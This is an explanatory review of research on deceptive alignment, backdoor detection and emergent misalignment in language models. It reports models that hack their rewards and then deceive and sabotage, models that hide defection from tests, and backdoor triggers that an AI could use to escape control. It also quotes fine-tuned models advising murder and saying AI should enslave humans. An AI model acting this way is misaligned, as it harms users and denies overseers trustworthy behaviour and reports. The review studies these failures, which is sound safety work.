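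Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, this almost always works if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For d = 100 and ε = one in a million, the samples can contain about 200,000 examples, and with enough votes the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If f* differs from f on one input in 1,024, as with the ten-bit trigger, the samples can contain only about 200 examples and the proof gives no useful guarantee. Rarer triggers are therefore easier to catch this way, although they are harder to detect from average sensitivity.

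When computing time is limited, the same method works for any efficiently learnable class. Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits and gives its answer at a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more questions deep. But a trigger that changes a tree's behaviour on very few inputs must lead to a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can therefore check the depth of the leaf, without any learning.

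Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can hide the change with obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Large networks can compute anything these circuits can, so no efficient defence works for every function that a network might represent. It is not known whether an efficient defence exists for Boolean formulas, one of the classes that Kearns and Valiant showed to be hard to learn.

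The theorem applies better to a model that someone has tampered with than to deceptive alignment. Gradient descent doesn't deliberately obfuscate a model as a cryptographer would, which helps the defender. But a real opportunity to escape control is not a random draw from the training inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The vote could also fail if the inductive bias of the original training favoured a deceptive policy, because fresh learners with the same bias might learn that policy from the same good behaviour and would then vote to accept the bad action.

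### Measurements that would decide between the sides

Hubinger uses bits to express how strongly training might favour deceptive models. A modest change in the method might reverse a 10-bit advantage, which is about a thousand to one, but with a 10,000-bit advantage developers may have to redesign training completely. Carlsmith's argument allows for training to favour non-deceptive models instead. The two make different predictions about how the gap changes, which is easier to test than its size in any one system.

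Researchers could train many copies of a model on a task that it can solve perfectly either by pursuing the intended goal or by pursuing a simpler goal and reasoning one step further to the intended behaviour. They would then test which goal each copy pursues in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and repeat the experiment with more complicated intended goals. If Hubinger's simplicity argument is right, the simpler goal should become more common as the intended goal takes longer to specify. If the model only needs a pointer to a goal it already represents, as Carlsmith suggests, complexity should make little difference once the model has learned to understand the intended goal in earlier training. Several thousand runs could measure a gap of about 10 bits, at which the less likely goal appears about once in a thousand runs. Measuring larger gaps would require estimates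 of volume in weight space like those of Scherlis and Belrose.

Researchers could use the same models to measure how speed trades off against simplicity. They would vary how many steps of reasoning the simpler goal requires, and limit the number of layers or written steps. If one extra step cancelled a simplicity advantage of many bits, Carlsmith's optimism about speed would look justified. If even a long chain of reasoning made little difference, Hubinger would be right to expect little help from speed.

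To test path dependence, researchers could train models on the same material in different orders, teaching some how AI training works before they acquire goals and others afterwards. If all the models behaved alike outside the training data, the stories about rough goals and pointers would matter much less than the overall bias. If researchers could replace a model's goal with a small change to its weights that left its abilities intact, this would count against Belrose and Pope's view that goals are only summaries of habits.

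These measurements are most informative on models that can't yet recognise a test. Hubinger suggests offering models fake opportunities to misbehave, but expects this to stop working as they get better at spotting the fakes. Training a model not to misbehave in these tests might only make it more cautious about when to defect, and the test results would then look the same as if training had removed the goal.

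## Experiments on how trained models generalise beyond their data

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

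Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. In these games, though, the main evidence that running right is easier to learn than fetching the coin is that the agents learned to run right.

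Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later collect coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more varied training, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

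### Insecure code

Language models can also learn far more than their training data require. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time on new coding tasks and gave harmful answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions unrelated to code. The original model never gave harmful answers to those questions. The fine-tuned model advised one user to have her husband killed, and told another that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

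The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that it was only 6% for GPT-4o on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three other kinds: models trained on secure code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, and models trained on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class about security. None of the three showed similar broad misbehaviour. Since the third kind saw the same code, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalises from the intent the code seems to reveal, which is malicious when an assistant slips flaws into a customer's program but helpful when it supplies them to a teacher.

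The teaching result has another possible explanation. The request for insecure code is part of the input, so the model might simply learn to write insecure code when asked. None of the eight test questions asks for insecure code, so a model that had learned this rule would answer them normally, whatever it had inferred about intent.

How often the models gave misaligned answers also depended partly on format. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences under an instruction to be evil, removed the instruction, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the resulting 14,927 sequences. Misaligned answers were most common when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples. Likewise, models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of Python code. The models therefore generalised beyond their training tasks, but not equally across formats.

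*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found misalignment in a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no safety training. After fine-tuning, this model answered every question with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a web programming task. Versions trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, unlike versions trained on secure code. The exact rates are uncertain, because some answers were both misaligned and ordinary insecure code, such as a script that displays the message "join my cult".

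### Why a broad lesson might be easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on three sets of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these sets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. A model could fit each set in an obvious narrow way, such as by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on the different sets had changed internally in nearly the same direction.

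Their later paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), explains this by inductive bias. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), the model learns the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser than the narrow one.

A model with two adjustable numbers, much simpler than anything in these papers, shows how that can happen. Suppose the model's tendency to give harmful answers is b + ac on medical questions and b on all others. The adjustable numbers are b, a general shift, and c, a shift tied to medicine, while a is the strength of the model's internal signal that a question is medical. Both b and c start at 0, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice has to raise b + ac to 1.

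A purely narrow solution keeps b at 0 and sets c to 1/a. Gradient descent doesn't find it, because each step changes b and c in the ratio of 1 to a. It ends at

b = 1/(1 + a²), c = a/(1 + a²).

Half of the shift applies to every topic if a = 1, and 80% does if a = 0.5. When a = 0.5, gradient descent reaches b = 0.8 and c = 0.4, for a total squared change of 0.8. The narrow solution fits the medical data just as well, but it needs c = 2, for a total squared change of 4, five times as much.

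In this sketch, the model learns the broad solution because a general shift is available and nothing in the data penalises it. The explanation doesn't depend on there being more ways to be broadly harmful, or on "be harmful" being a shorter phrase than "be harmful about medicine". Harmless answers on other topics would push b back towards 0. In a related result, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed insecure code with benign examples and found that misalignment emerged only if at least 75% of the code was insecure.

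### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

The sketch assumes that the model already has a general tendency towards harm, which training can strengthen. Nadaf looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that had been through ordinary instruction training. He had the model write a response and then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in the network's activations reflected only the description of the speaker.

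Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, sets from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. The model therefore represents recklessness similarly across subjects, even before it is fine-tuned on bad advice.

Nadaf then tested whether these directions affect misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When he removed the directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0%, but removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding random directions of the same size produced none.

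This is good evidence that the broad behaviour depends on something the model already had. It is weaker evidence that the narrow solution is harder to learn, because the model trained without these directions didn't give bad advice even on the training topic, where its score for doing so fell from 90% to 0%. Removing the directions may have left it unable to play a reckless character on any topic, and so unable to learn the narrow solution at all.

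Nadaf also measured the first step of training on insecure code, and on the same code with the teaching explanation. In 69% of 75 groups of test prompts, the code without the explanation pushed the model further towards misaligned answers. The difference was about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed the model the same way slightly more directly than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the difference no longer appeared in the model's answers. Models trained on insecure code alone were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on code with the teaching explanation 4.5% to 8.0%. The comparison behind the intent explanation therefore failed to replicate in this model.

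Nadaf also found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the weight changes that misaligned models share as along random ones. This bears on the volume hypothesis, because if training favoured broad misalignment for occupying a large region of weight space, the loss might be unusually flat in the directions that lead there. However, he measured the curvature around the original model, so the result doesn't show whether broad solutions occupy more or less volume than narrow ones once training has finished.

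The two-number sketch also predicts that, with bad advice on k subjects and an equally strong signal for each, the share of the shift that applies everywhere is k/(k + a²). For a = 1, this share rises from 50% with one subject to 80% with four. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Misaligned answers became slightly more probable than the separate effects would suggest, but the sign of this difference reversed when he also counted changes in the probability of good answers. In judged answers, the four-subject model was misaligned 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-subject models, but this difference could be due to chance.

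### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on false but harmless answers can also cause broad misalignment. They asked a model for wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, and had it rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. With the mathematics data, training on the mildest errors led to misaligned answers 4% of the time, and training on the worst errors led to them over 60% of the time. Training on correct answers did not raise the rate.

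Before fine-tuning, they also measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. In all four subjects, this preference correlated with later misalignment at above 0.8. But each correlation rests on only five levels of wrongness, and the worst answers also differed in other ways. Making an answer more wrong three times over can turn it into nonsense, and training a model to produce nonsense might teach it to play an assistant that doesn't care about its users.

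A second experiment held the false claim constant. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent facts that the model was confident about and produced two kinds of training data that contradicted each one. For the first kind, they generated answers by instructing a model to assert the false version and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed the instructions before training. Models trained on the first kind were more misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

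After training, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's activations, to estimate how far the model still represented the original fact as true. Among models trained on the first kind of data, this estimate had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, excluding one fact about Pluto that didn't fit. They conclude that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to say what it doesn't believe. The model seems to generalise from "say this false thing" to "be dishonest", much as other models generalise from insecure code to general malice. But the two kinds of data also differed in wording. And because the probe was applied after training, the same change in the model might have caused both its continued belief in the original fact and its misalignment.

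The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so a developer who checked the training data only for harmful content would not have expected a problem.

### Reward hacking and the wording of a prompt

The experiments so far trained models to imitate fixed answers. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect when a model learns to trick its reward system, a behaviour known as reward hacking. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learn to hack their rewards can go on to deceive people and sabotage work without being trained to.

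Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made this worse. This makes sense if training teaches the model what kind of assistant it is, as well as what to do. A model rewarded for cheating when the prompt forbids it is learning to disobey, but if the prompt permits cheating, the model can cheat and still be cooperative. This suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Wichers and colleagues (2025) report that it improves alignment at test time.

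Part of the benefit could come from using any distinctive prompt, whatever it said. Suppose we add a third number to the two-number sketch, for a shift that applies only when the special prompt is present. If the signals are equally strong, gradient descent splits the change equally among the three numbers. Only a third of the change then applies to other topics without the prompt, compared with half before.

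This can't explain why permitting and forbidding prompts have opposite effects. Nadaf also found that a scrambled inoculation prompt had only about a tenth of the effect of a meaningful one of the same length. But he measured only the first step of training and did not check whether the advantage lasted.

The sketch also predicts that when the special prompt returns, two-thirds of the harmful shift applies to every topic, so the remedy has hidden much of the problem. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this pattern in language models. Inoculation prompting, mixing in other data and later training on benign examples all made models look safe on general questions, but the misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the training data.

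### Models that barely change

Emergent misalignment has appeared in many models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, compared with less than 5% before. The model trained on career advice was most misaligned on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training data, and less so on questions about its own character or everyday relationships.

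Other models hardly change at all. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the training subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

For example, a rise in deceptive answers from 60% to 77% is a shift of 0.425. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, and its last column shows the change in the share of answers that made sense.

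| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

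The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have learned to prevent the problem. But Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical reason for the small change in Qwen3.8-27B. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. 48 of this model's 64 layers use a state-space mechanism instead of attention to move information between positions, and the additions did not change that mechanism. Full fine-tuning might give a different result.

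It is also too early to call recent models immune. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found misalignment rates above 60% in Qwen3.6-27B. They also tested Gemma-4-31B, and its deception figure is not reassuring either, although deceptive answers were already common before fine-tuning and the formula magnifies changes when the rate has little room left to rise.

In this comparison, the original insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers on the eight standard questions when averaged over the eight models, though discriminatory answers increased. Nadaf cites a stronger negative finding from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers train and score the models. Domingues and colleagues used one set of training settings and one run for each combination. They also cite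 Gupta and colleagues (2026), who found that the measured rate changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers.

The relation to model size is also unclear. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment was more common in larger and more capable models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation. Recognising the flaws in insecure code as deliberate, and so malicious, may require a more capable model than recognising bad medical advice. That would explain why size matters for some datasets and not others, but none of these experiments tests this explanation.

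### Was "simpler" measured beforehand?

An explanation by simplicity is circular unless someone measures simplicity before knowing which behaviour will win.

Two studies did take measurements beforehand. Nadaf showed that a representation of a reckless speaker was available, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured disbelief. Both measurements help to predict when misalignment will spread, but neither study measured simplicity or compared how hard the broad and narrow behaviours are to learn.

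Rank-1 adapters provide the closest thing to a measured description length. They change a weight matrix only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers, so they need far fewer numbers than the full matrix. Betley and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' finding that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment, so the broad behaviour has a fairly short description, given the original model. Determining whether the broad or narrow behaviour is simpler would also require an equally thorough search for a small change that produces only the narrow one.

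To test the claim, researchers could estimate a, the strength of a topic's signal relative to the general one, for a range of topics in the original model. They could then fine-tune the model on bad advice about each topic and measure how far the resulting shift spreads. If the sketch is roughly right, about 80% of the shift should spread when a is 0.5, but only 10% when a is 3, so topics that the model distinguishes sharply should be safer to fine-tune on. If spread had no relation to a, the broad solution's advantage would have to come from something else.

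### Pretraining or architecture

The link between insecure code and praise for dictators must come from data rather than the transformer's architecture, because a network with random weights has no concept of either. Human authors are a plausible source, since people who are reckless or malicious in one field are often so in others, and a model can predict text better by representing what kind of person is writing. Nadaf favours this explanation. The base-model result fits it, as do cases where no single training example is harmful. Domingues and colleagues cite an example from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in which the training data were facts that together implied a persona.

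The origin of the representation is still uncertain, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been instruction-trained. Its directions also overlap considerably with those that represent the model's usual assistant character, so training after pretraining may have created or sharpened it. He says repeating the extraction on a base model would be the most valuable next measurement.

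Even if pretraining supplies the link, the optimiser still affects how a model uses it. In the two-number sketch, the general tendency and the topic signal would both come from pretraining, but gradient descent determines how much each one changes. The published comparisons between models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the optimiser, because the models differ in data, architecture and later training all at once.

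A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same architecture on different text. In one corpus, authors would be consistently careful or careless across subjects, as people tend to be. In the other, researchers would rearrange the documents so that an author's carelessness about code did not predict carelessness in the same author's medical advice. If fine-tuning on insecure code corrupted only the first model's medical advice, pretraining data would explain the spread. If it corrupted both models' advice equally, the cause would be the architecture or the optimiser. Small models would be enough if they could learn to represent different authors.

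### Spreading good behaviour

Training on narrow good data might improve a model's behaviour broadly, just as training on narrow bad data can worsen it. Betley and colleagues report some evidence for this from Wang and colleagues, who found that further training on a fairly small number of benign examples notably reduced misalignment, even when the examples all came from a single subject different from that of the bad data.

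The sketch shows how far such a repair might go. A model that has learned bad medical advice with a = 1 has b and c both at 0.5. If it is then trained on good financial advice until its harmful tendency on finance falls to 0, gradient descent splits this change too, lowering b to 0.25 and giving finance its own shift of −0.25. The harmful tendency halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, on subjects that neither dataset covered, but falls only from 1 to 0.75 on medical questions. General tests would therefore show much more improvement than tests on the original subject, which is what *Conditional misalignment* found after benign fine-tuning.

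Repairing a damaged model is easier to demonstrate than improving a sound one. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before fine-tuning, so its answers to them couldn't have shown an improvement. Most of the datasets in Domingues and colleagues' study had a matching version with good answers to the same prompts. Training on the good versions caused almost no increase in bad behaviour, but the researchers used them as controls, not to improve the models. A better test would start with a model that has obvious faults, train it on honest answers in one subject, and check whether it became more honest under pressure in other subjects.

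Well-intentioned training could also spread bad behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model has no way to distinguish a true update from a falsehood if the update contradicts what it has already learned. Developers routinely make such updates when the world changes. The study tested false facts, so the risk from true ones is still a conjecture. But the study suggests training the model on documents that explain how and why a fact changed, not just on the new answer.
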